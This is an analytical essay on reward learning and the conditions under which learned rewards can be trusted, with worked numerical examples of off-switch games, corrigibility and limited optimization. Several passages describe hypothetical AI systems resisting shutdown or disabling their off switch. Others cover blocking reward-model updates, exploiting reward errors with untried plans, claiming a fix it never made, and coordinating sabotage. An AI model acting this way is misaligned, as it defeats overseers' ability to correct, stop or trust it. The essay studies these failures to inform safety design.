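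Sometimes people's choices don't follow a consistent ranking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which most people prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. When the log odds for each pair are weighted by how often the starting policy produces that pair, their average favours a and b over c and d. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is higher on average for c and d. The average log odds are dominated by one pair, b and d, in which b wins 98% of the time. That pair has less influence on the reward because the reward is fitted to win rates, which can't exceed 100%.

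Ranking outcomes correctly is also not enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one plan always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 with 20% probability and 0 otherwise. The second plan has the higher average, 2 against 1. A reward model that learned the square root of the reward would rank the outcomes 10, 1 and 0 correctly, but it would give the second plan an average of only 0.63 and the first an average of 1, so optimizing it would lead to the first plan.

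A policy trained to win comparisons can make the same mistake. If the probability that one outcome beats another is the logistic function of their difference in reward, the certain plan beats the risky one 58% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that maximizing this probability can lead to a different policy from maximizing reward. If the choices follow Bradley–Terry, developers can avoid the problem by using the logistic function only to infer the differences in reward, then training the policy on those differences.

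## Rare decisions with large consequences

Maximum likelihood gives every recorded choice equal weight. If 999 choices reveal little about what a person wants and one reveals nearly everything, that one is still only a thousandth of the data. A similar mismatch arises when a system acts, because most of its decisions may hardly matter while a few have large or permanent effects.

### A goal reached on the hundredth day

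Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to accomplish an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal and how the task leads to it can predict all 100, but minor errors about the plan could bring its accuracy below 99%.

Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day. Its loss, the sum of −log(probability of what happened), is 1.0 for the first 99 days and 4.6 for day 100, or 5.6 in total. Suppose the goal model is right about the goal but slightly wrong about the person's routine, and gives the actual behaviour a probability of 94% each day. Its loss is 6.2, so maximum likelihood picks the wrong model even with day 100 in the data. In the case of Alice's procrastination, the last day at least corrected the observer's estimate.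 The enjoyment model will also predict that the person continues the boring task when a short cut to the goal appears.

Steinhardt and Evans expect most available data to be short snapshots of many people rather than long records of one person. In that case, 99% of the snapshots would show boring work, 1% would show somebody reaching a goal, and nothing would connect the work to the goal.

They suggest identifying the important predictions, meaning the ones most closely tied to the reward, and concentrating on getting them right. In the example, counting day 100 twice raises the enjoyment model's loss to 10.2 and barely changes the goal model's, so the goal model ends up with the lower loss. But this requires knowing that day 100 is the important one, and counting it twice amounts to claiming that the person's choice is less noisy on that day than on the others.

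Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, account for consequences without changing the likelihood. They argue that when a Bayesian calculation is too hard to do exactly, as is often the case, the approximation should be most accurate where errors would lead to harmful decisions. This requires specifying how bad each wrong decision would be. In reward learning, that depends on the reward the developers are trying to infer, so they would need some independent evidence about what matters, such as the person's own explanation of why they do the boring task.

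A more realistic model may not predict better on average if the details it captures rarely matter. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that, in a less simple example, a model that includes the exam would win on likelihood. It would predict that a student preparing for the exam skips the chapters the exam doesn't cover, unlike one who reads for pleasure. But they point to a case where the same expectation failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models built on trees predicted text less well than n-gram models, which look only at the last few words. The tree structure made a difference mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting it right hardly improved the average score.

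This history shows that a truer model can predict worse than a less true one, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Today's large language models have no built-in syntax trees, and they predict text far better than n-gram models did. A flexible network with enough detailed data might therefore learn that the student is working towards an exam, but a developer who sees only a good average score can't tell whether it has.

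### Which step earned the reward

The usual choice model depends only on summed rewards, so comparisons of whole episodes constrain only the totals. The reward model can therefore assign the value of a decisive step to another step that usually accompanies it.

Suppose a coding agent can repair a fault and write a note saying that the fault is repaired. The repair is worth 2 to the users and the note is worth nothing. In every recorded episode the agent does both or neither, and people prefer an episode with both to one with neither 88% of the time. Any rewards for the repair and the note that add up to 2 predict this figure.

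| Reward for repair, reward for note | Both steps beat neither | Repair alone beats neither | Note alone beats neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 50% | 88% |

Under the rewards in the last row, the agent gains nothing by making the repair and can earn the full 2 with the note alone. An even split can also lead the agent to skip the repair if the repair uses resources. For example, if it uses computing time worth 1.2, its true net gain is 0.8, but its net gain under the learned reward is −0.2.

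Moving credit between steps is harmless if the optimal policy stays the same, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). For example, if a reward gives 2 for the note only after the agent has made the repair, the agent still has to make the repair to collect the 2.

To tell the table's rows apart, developers need episodes that contain one step without the other. Suppose they compare "repair alone" with "neither" 20 times and credit the repair if it wins at least 15 times. If either the first or the last row is correct, they will pick the wrong one less than 3% of the time. *R³L* (2026) describes producing such contrasts in training with two attempts that are identical up to a pivotal point and then diverge, so that only what follows can explain why one succeeded.

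Another option is to judge every step, which researchers call *process supervision*. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that this is expensive because an expert or a formal verifier has to check each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on judgements of individual steps picked better solutions than those trained on outcomes, regardless of the amount of data. But a model that learns to judge steps is also a reward model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can be biased and open to hacking. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, comparing shorter clips also makes it easier to tell which actions deserve credit, although Van Roy's example of the halfway point shows that people who judge short clips may reward progress alone.

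Judging every step is not always necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the totals of whole episodes are enough to learn step rewards if the candidate rewards include the true one and the data have good coverage. With high probability, the error in the expected return of a policy is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate rewards) / n),

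where H is the number of steps and n the number of episodes. C compares how often the policy takes an action in a given situation with how often the data contain it, and is the largest such ratio. They extend the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons. In the coding example, the data never show the agent writing the note while the fault remains, so C is infinite for a policy that does this, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If 1% of the recorded episodes showed it, C would be 100, and the same guarantee would take 100 times as many episodes as for a policy that behaves as in the data.

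Misplaced credit also occurs in practice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that learned rewards picked up features that merely accompanied the right behaviour, and that these rewards led to undesirable behaviour on three benchmark tasks. Agents can develop a similar confusion even without a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and trained agents confuse running right with getting the coin.

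*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) changes the choice model instead of the data. People are sensitive to striking moments, so the network gives each step a weight as well as a reward and predicts choices from the weighted sum of rewards. On four tasks in which a simulated robot navigates a maze, policies trained with this method scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard method and 59 for policies trained on the benchmark's own reward.

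Kim and colleagues conclude that their method can produce a "well-specified reward" and pick out critical events. They support this with one successful and one failed stretch of behaviour, in which the learned reward rises as the robot nears the goal and the weights peak when it turns or flips over. They use "well specified" to mean adequate for decisions. But they train the policy on the step rewards without the weights, so a step with a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 5 adds 0.05 to the total that predicts people's choices but 5 to the policy's total reward.

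Even when every episode is scored correctly, the optimizer still has to determine which steps led to that score. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, gives every step of an episode the same credit. *My FAULT* (2026) tested GRPO on failed episodes in which another language model had marked the decisive error, and found that GRPO was close to random at locating that error. With enough varied episodes, these mistakes in assigning credit can average out, since episodes in which the decisive error is corrected score higher than those in which it isn't. Needing so many episodes makes training slow, especially on long tasks, even though the reward is correct.

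### When later training can correct mistakes

Rare errors matter less when developers can correct them in time. In 2021 Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper on comparing video clips, described a *low-stakes* setting, in which any small number of decisions has little effect. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a system behave well in new situations.

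Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let Uₜ(y) be the total value to expect if the system outputs y at decision t and behaves as intended from then on. The definition uses two quantities:

- ρ is the most that any one decision can change this value.
- k is the retraining delay: by decision t + k, the developers have trained the system on everything up to decision t.

The target is a total value that falls short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant times ρk√T.

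The argument first divides the total loss among the decisions. Since Uₜ assumes ideal behaviour after decision t, the ideal output at the next decision has the same value as the actual output at t, so Uₜ₊₁(ideal output) = Uₜ(actual output). Summing Uₜ(ideal output) − Uₜ(actual output) over all decisions therefore cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the total loss, which is the difference in value between ideal behaviour throughout and the system's actual behaviour.

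Each of these differences concerns a situation that arose, so the developers can train on it without anticipating it. When the situations change, the system may do badly until retraining adapts it, but at low stakes the losses are small. In standard online learning, where a system learns from each decision in turn, gradient descent's total loss over T decisions grows only as √T if the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. On this argument, a good objective and continued training are enough.

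Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano offers this last step as a reasonable expectation rather than a proof. Nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Low stakes also do not make a bad objective safe. Thousands of small changes can add up to a big one, and things can go badly wrong if people don't understand the small changes.

If each decision contributes at most 1 to the total value, the total over T decisions is at most T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant, the permitted loss at T = 1,000,000 is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 10% of that maximum. At T = 10,000, the permitted loss is 100 × 100 = 10,000, which equals the maximum, so nothing is guaranteed.

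| Number of decisions | Permitted loss, k = 1 | Permitted loss, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These figures assume a perfect objective. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) add a term for a flawed one. The bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong after training has succeeded. If ε′ is 1%, the loss in the bottom right cell of the table doubles to 2%, and further decisions never bring it below 1%. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out during training, but they worry about systematic ones. If raters consistently prefer a charming answer with a small mistake, continued training teaches the system to keep giving such answers.

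Their paper sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research in a sealed datacentre, which the developers reset after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions sabotaging the research would require, and how likely the agent is to take that many. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance of at least one bad action is 63%, but the chance of at least five is only 0.3%. So the same error rate could be acceptable if sabotage requires five bad actions but far too high if it requires one. The errors may not be independent, though, because a system that wanted to do harm could coordinate them. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about each error.

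### Plans that nobody has tried

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, describes how reward learning could fail before developers correct the reward model. Jenner assumes that the developers have a perfect but expensive source of judgements, that they keep updating the reward model on it, and that the system pursues the reward model's score. The reward model is wrong only about some situations unlike its training data. Jenner calls the exploitation of such errors *reward model hacking*.

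If the system finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error, raters see each new kind of behaviour and the developers can correct the reward model. But a system that can plan may use its knowledge of the world to work out a high-scoring sequence of actions without trying it first. If the first attempt does irreversible damage, the correction comes too late. The system might also foresee that an update would stop the plan, which would give it a reason to prevent the update.

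Such a plan could resemble the result of searching for the image that a classifier scores highest as a Dalmatian. That image is not a picture of a dog. Jenner thinks most strange situations with very high scores would be bad for people.

Jenner's objection does not refute Christiano's argument, because a single decision that can cause a catastrophe makes ρ enormous and takes the system out of the low-stakes setting. It shows that a good source of judgements and constant retraining are not enough outside that setting. Jenner considers several replies:

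- *Better reward models may be robust enough.* They would have to be right, or at least not badly wrong, across the whole space of possible situations, since the planner searches for the exceptions. Jenner thinks this is possible but worries that a reward model able to generalize so well might itself be dangerous.
- *Developers could penalize unfamiliar outcomes.* Recognizing that an outcome is strange should be easier than scoring it correctly. But the system would then have a reason to keep the world from changing, which nobody intended.
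- *The system could use many possible reward functions instead of one.* As with combined reward models, any shared error would remain, and relying on the lowest score leads back to penalizing whatever is unfamiliar.
- *Developers could keep the system close to plans they already trust*, for example with the usual penalty on drift. The trusted plans may include some bad ones with high scores, and a very short list of approved plans would make the system of little use.

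Jenner guesses that the problem is serious and needs a deliberate solution, but leaves open whether one exists within reward learning. The first reply is the hardest to assess, because success on familiar situations is weak evidence about the situations a planner would seek out. The second looks more promising if the system responds to unfamiliar situations by asking for help instead of avoiding them.

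*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them can't tell which is which before choosing, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

When rare decisions have large consequences, a low average loss is little reassurance. Suppose the chance of an irreversible mistake at decision t is 0.01/√t. Over a million decisions, the average chance is only 0.002%, but the expected number of mistakes is 20 and the chance of avoiding all of them is about 2 in a billion. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require the total risk added relative to a human mentor to approach zero. They prove that, in general, an algorithm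 must either keep asking the mentor for help or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, both the added risk and the rate of asking can approach zero. A later paper extends this result to an agent that must also earn high reward.

The guarantee is limited by the quality of the mentor, and it covers algorithms designed to ask the mentor. A planner pursuing a flawed reward might score higher by not asking, so the developers would have to enforce the rule by some means other than the reward.

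The stakes change what a learned reward must get right. If people can undo mistakes, a reward is adequate when its average error is small on the situations that arise, and developers can improve it while the system is in use. If one mistake can be permanent, the reward must not badly overrate any plan the system could carry out, unless something else would stop the plan. Suppose the designers accept an average loss of 0.01 per decision. If a mistake causes a loss of 1, they can tolerate one mistake in 100 decisions, and about 300 trials without a mistake would support a rate that low with 95% confidence. If a mistake causes a loss of a million, they can tolerate one in 100 million, and they would need about 300 million trials without a mistake, all resembling the decisions the system will face.

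## Which sense the arguments for safe reward learning need

Three main arguments hold that developers can safely build AI systems on learned rewards. The recovery argument is that enough human data will reveal the intended reward. The assistance-game argument is that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. The limited-optimization argument is that an imperfect learned reward can be safe if developers limit how hard the system searches for high scores. The recovery argument requires a statistically well-specified model, while some forms of the limited-optimization argument don't require a true model.

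### Recovering the intended reward

The recovery argument runs as follows:

1. The candidate rewards include the intended one, and the choice model correctly describes how people choose given that reward. This is statistical well-specification.
2. Any candidates that predict the same choices also lead to equally good behaviour. This is identification.
3. The data cover the answers and situations that the optimized policy will produce. This is coverage.
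4. With enough data, fitting therefore finds a reward close to the intended one wherever it matters.
5. The optimizer finds a policy that is nearly the best for the learned reward, so regret is small. This is adequacy.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this. In its model, a person who knows the true reward repeatedly gives a robot orders, some of them bad. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders, then takes the action that is best under its estimate. If the probability that the estimate is exactly right approaches 1, the robot's average reward approaches the highest possible. The proof relies on rewards being bounded, which limits how much reward a wrong estimate can lose. If that limit is 10 per decision and the estimate is wrong 1% of the time, the average reward is at most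 0.1 below the highest possible.

The theorem assumes that the robot's estimate converges to the truth, which already requires well-specification and identification. The estimate can be exactly right only if there are finitely many candidates. If the weights vary continuously, it can only come close, so one also needs a bound showing that a small error in the reward causes only a small regret.

More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make a false model true. Developers could instead enlarge the model class until it probably contains the truth. This works for features of the reward in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, where a robot with extra, irrelevant features still reaches the highest possible average reward. But those simulations assume the right form of choice model. If developers also allow for every possible human bias, no behaviour rules out any reward, as Armstrong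 and Mindermann show. The class therefore has to be large enough to contain the truth and small enough for the data to identify it, and the robustness theorems show that even a slightly wrong choice model can spoil the learned reward.

### A machine that lets people switch it off

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward as their payoff, but only the person knows what that reward is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses one to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. Stuart Russell, a co-author and computer scientist at Berkeley, has made assistance games the centre of his approach to AI safety.

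The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person approves the action exactly when it is good, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the machine defers.

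| What the machine believes | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 with probability 0.6, −2 with probability 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| +1 with probability 0.6, −1 with probability 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| +1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 for certain, but the person wrongly objects 5% of the time | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| As in the first row, but the person approves at random half the time | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

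Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine tries to maximize the person's reward, which it doesn't know.
2. Its prior, the probabilities it starts with, allows for the possibility that the action is bad.
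3. The person stops bad actions and allows good ones, and the machine's choice model reflects this.
4. Asking costs nothing, and the machine has no better way to learn about the reward.

For a single decision, these premises require less than statistical well-specification. If the bad outcome is really worth −2 but the machine's prior puts it at −1, as in the second row of the table, the prior excludes the truth and the machine still defers. It only has to take seriously the possibility that the action is harmful. But if its prior rules out any bad outcome, the machine gains nothing by deferring, and any doubt about the person's judgement makes acting at once look better. If the true values are those in the first row, acting at once earns −0.2 on average, while deferring earns 0.6.

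The person doesn't have to be perfectly rational. With logistic noise and β = 1, the person approves a good action 73% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is still worth 0.34. For a bell-shaped belief about the action's value, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from deferring is

σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess).

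The gain therefore depends on how uncertain the machine is and how well the person's approval tracks the value of the action. Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler pressing a big red off switch would be little evidence of how well it is driving.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is ineffective, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

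Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little doubt about the person's signals it can take to stop a machine from deferring. An assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if the user's answer is always right. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth

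0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The assistant then books without asking. That is sensible if its prior is sensible, but Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get such details right. The machine must also value learning in the first place. The usual theorem about the value of information assumes that it maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is computationally intractable in general.

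A machine may also have information that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, while the machine has information about which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

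| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks but can't tell the user which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Acting without permission here is adequate for decisions, even though it removes the user's chance to object. But it relies on the machine having the right payoffs. If legacy code on version 2.0 actually had a payoff of −10 instead of −1, the same policy would average −0.5.

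Garber and colleagues also find that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should, provided certain conditions hold. These include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed.

### Rewards that the machine leaves out

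Milli and colleagues simulated robots that had the wrong list of features. Robots whose lists included extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the right list. Robots whose lists were missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order.

Suppose a robot chooses between a fast, a medium and a slow route and scores them only by speed. Its owner orders the medium route because it is the safest. Whether the robot thinks its owner likes or dislikes speed, the fast or the slow route scores higher, so it never obeys this order. A robot that also considered safety could infer that its owner values it and follow the order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

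They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, with a generous limit on the size of the weights, will obey the first order it receives if any weights could make that order the best one. So the robot can obey every order for an initial period and check what fraction of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first. If that fraction is well below 100%, its features are probably wrong and it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this improved results for robots with missing features and didn't worsen them for the others.

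*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case this test would miss. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, so it passes the test, but it then always performs the bad version.

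In Carey's main example, a plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine calculates the plan's value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the plan whatever θ is, and the person's orders can't change that because the machine uses them only as evidence about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, where the plan is worth −50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which the other cases can't make up because the outcome is never worth more than 2. A shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

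Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. Suppose the formula is right, but the prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. The machine then assigns probability 1 to the plan being worth 2 and treats any order to stop as a mistake by the person. Observing the person for longer cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

Building in obedience to the shutdown command helps in Carey's example. The person can ask for the safe alternative, which has a payoff of 1 if the machine works properly, and can shut the machine down for a payoff of 0 if it doesn't. The average payoff is 0.9. But a faulty machine may avoid situations where the command works. Compensating it for being shut down prevents this if avoiding the command would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it would leave it slightly better off. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on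 a small, verified module that still works when the prior or the reward is wrong, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove this module.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a general model of an agent that maximizes the expected value of a proxy reward. If being off is worth 0 forever and the proxy gives catastrophic situations even a small positive reward, the agent prefers a catastrophe to being off.

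### When the machine has finished learning

A machine that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, presents this as an objection to using uncertainty to keep machines under control. Suppose a machine considers three possible rewards equally likely and starts acting on one of them. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that this reward is wrong. If it can't tell which of the other two is right, and people would pursue the right one without it, it has a reason to let itself be shut down. But it would expect to achieve more of the right reward by staying on, finding out which one that is, and pursuing it itself. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

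In the off-switch example, suppose the machine can disable its switch and then observe whether the action is worth +1 (probability 0.6) or −2 (probability 0.4), and that it has a fallback plan it values at 0.5. The machine then values disabling the switch at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for deferring, so it has an incentive to disable the switch. The person also gains if the machine is right about the fallback plan, but if that plan is really worth −2, the average result is −0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create such an incentive.

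Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn the reward from observation, but the Arbital essay argues that this would also remove the machine's reason to defer. The machine defers because it expects people to act differently depending on which reward is right, and if they do, it can learn the reward by watching them.

Milli and colleagues' theorems describe the same change without any resistance to shutdown. As the robot's estimate improves, it obeys less often, until it follows only orders that are actually best. This is desirable if the model is well specified, because the robot disobeys only mistaken orders. But the person can no longer stop the robot just by giving an order, and has to rely on the estimate being right.

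Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Russell replied that a machine with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing, and that it could become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers had given every better reward a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain, and that it then maximizes the average of the rewards it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down. According to the post, their main disagreement is over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values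 that nobody can correct.

Russell also argued that the prior need not contain the exact intended reward. If it contains a reward whose pursuit would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, a machine that maximized it would still do far better than people could on their own. He thus replaced the requirement that the model be well specified with the requirement that it include a good enough reward, but he assumed that the machine would settle on that reward. A misspecified model can settle on a much worse one even when the candidates include the exact intended reward, as happened with the raters swayed by charm.

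Despite this objection, uncertainty can still help while a machine is learning, because it can make the machine ask before acting, which may prevent many mistakes. But in the long run the assistance-game argument depends on the same well-specification, identification and coverage as the recovery argument, so deference is not an independent safeguard if those conditions fail.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

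The argument from limited optimization starts from a *reference policy*, such as a language model before reward training or a system that imitates people. Its premises are that this policy rarely does serious harm, that among the answers it typically gives, those with higher learned rewards are usually better, and that the optimizer can't move far from it. If all three are true, the learned reward is adequate for decisions, even if the model class doesn't contain the intended reward.

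The most common way to keep the optimizer close is the penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose ideal policy reweights answers by exp(r/λ). Write t for 1/λ, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the average intended reward with respect to t gives

rate of change = covariance of the intended and learned rewards under the current policy.

Weakening the penalty therefore helps as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the answers the policy *currently* gives. A positive correlation under the reference policy guarantees only that the first small step helps.

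In the earlier example, the learned reward's only error is scoring the garbled string Z at 5. As λ falls, the average intended reward rises from 0.90 to a peak of about 0.917 near λ = 0.52, where the covariance changes sign, and then drops to 0.07 at λ = 0.25. Developers who see only the learned reward would not notice the turning point.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* analyses training on human feedback as this kind of exponential reweighting. It concludes that the reweighting improves quality when the objective is stable and correct, but can amplify the error when the learned reward diverges from true quality.

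The penalty can also fail when very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly. Suppose a policy gives answers overrated by about a million 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score rises by about 1,000, while its average intended reward hardly changes. The divergence is only about 0.02 if errors of size x have a frequency of about 1/x² under the reference policy, but about 1,000 if their frequency is about e^(−x). Under heavy tails, a policy can therefore get a very high learned reward, incur almost no penalty, and be no more useful than the reference policy.

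Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can raise the intended reward without limit. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may not. Light tails also don't prevent every failure. The error for Z, for example, is only 5, but the intended reward is at most 1 and all of the error falls on the worst answer.

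### Pessimistic estimates

Another approach is to score each answer by the lowest reward that the evidence allows. Suppose the intended reward of every answer y is within w(y) of the learned reward r̂(y). A pessimistic optimizer maximizes the average of r̂(y) − w(y), which is never higher than the intended reward. Write L(π) for this cautious average, W(π) for the average of w under policy π, π̂ for the policy that maximizes L, and π\* for the truly best policy. Then

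J\*(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π\*) ≥ J\*(π\*) − 2W(π\*).

The regret is at most twice the average uncertainty about the answers the *best* policy gives. If the best policy always gives the correct answer P, and the reward of P is known to within 0.1, the regret is at most 0.2, however little anyone knows about Z. An ordinary optimizer needs the errors to be small on every answer it might choose, so pessimism greatly reduces how much the data must cover.

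Pessimism doesn't remove the need for a correct model, because setting the margins w(y) also requires assumptions. The raters swayed by charm pick answer Q over P 57% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model puts the reward of Q above that of P by between 0.26 and 0.34, with 95% confidence, although the intended difference is −0.2. The interval accounts only for the limited number of comparisons, so more data narrows it around the wrong value, and a pessimistic optimizer still chooses Q. To protect against bias, the margins must also allow for errors in the choice model, which requires independent knowledge of how large those errors can be.

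### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* avoids this requirement by limiting how much more likely the optimizer can make any action. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) announces this proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. Its example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by learned reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from these in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1%, it samples from the top 1%. Write π₀(a) for the reference policy's probability of action a. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and any other action gets probability zero. (An action on the boundary falls partly into each group.) Hence, for every action,

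π(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm under the reference policy) / q.

Sampling from the top 1% therefore raises expected harm at most a hundredfold. For example, if one in 100,000 ordinary trading strategies would crash the market, a 1% quantilizer picks such a strategy with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The proof doesn't require anyone to write down c, and it makes no assumption about the learned reward, so the bound holds even if that reward is misspecified or chosen by an adversary.

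In the earlier example, where one answer in 10,000 is overrated garbage and the rest have correctly scored rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is exact as long as q is at least 0.01%:

| Fraction sampled | Frequency of garbage | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (reference policy) | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.985 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It multiplies expected harm by at most n, for the same reason that it multiplies the average error by at most n. A limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a weaker guarantee. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. Another policy within the same divergence limit could take that action about 38% of the time.

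The guarantee also limits performance, because the limit applies equally to excellent actions. If the reference policy takes an excellent action once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. Lowering q would allow excellent actions more often, but would loosen the bound on harm by the same factor.

The limit also weakens when a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, and the reference policy takes each one independently with probability one in 1,000, so it carries out the whole plan once in a billion attempts. A 1% quantilizer could raise each step's probability to one in ten and the plan's to one in 1,000, a millionfold increase. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the hundredfold limit, but the system then has to compare complete plans.

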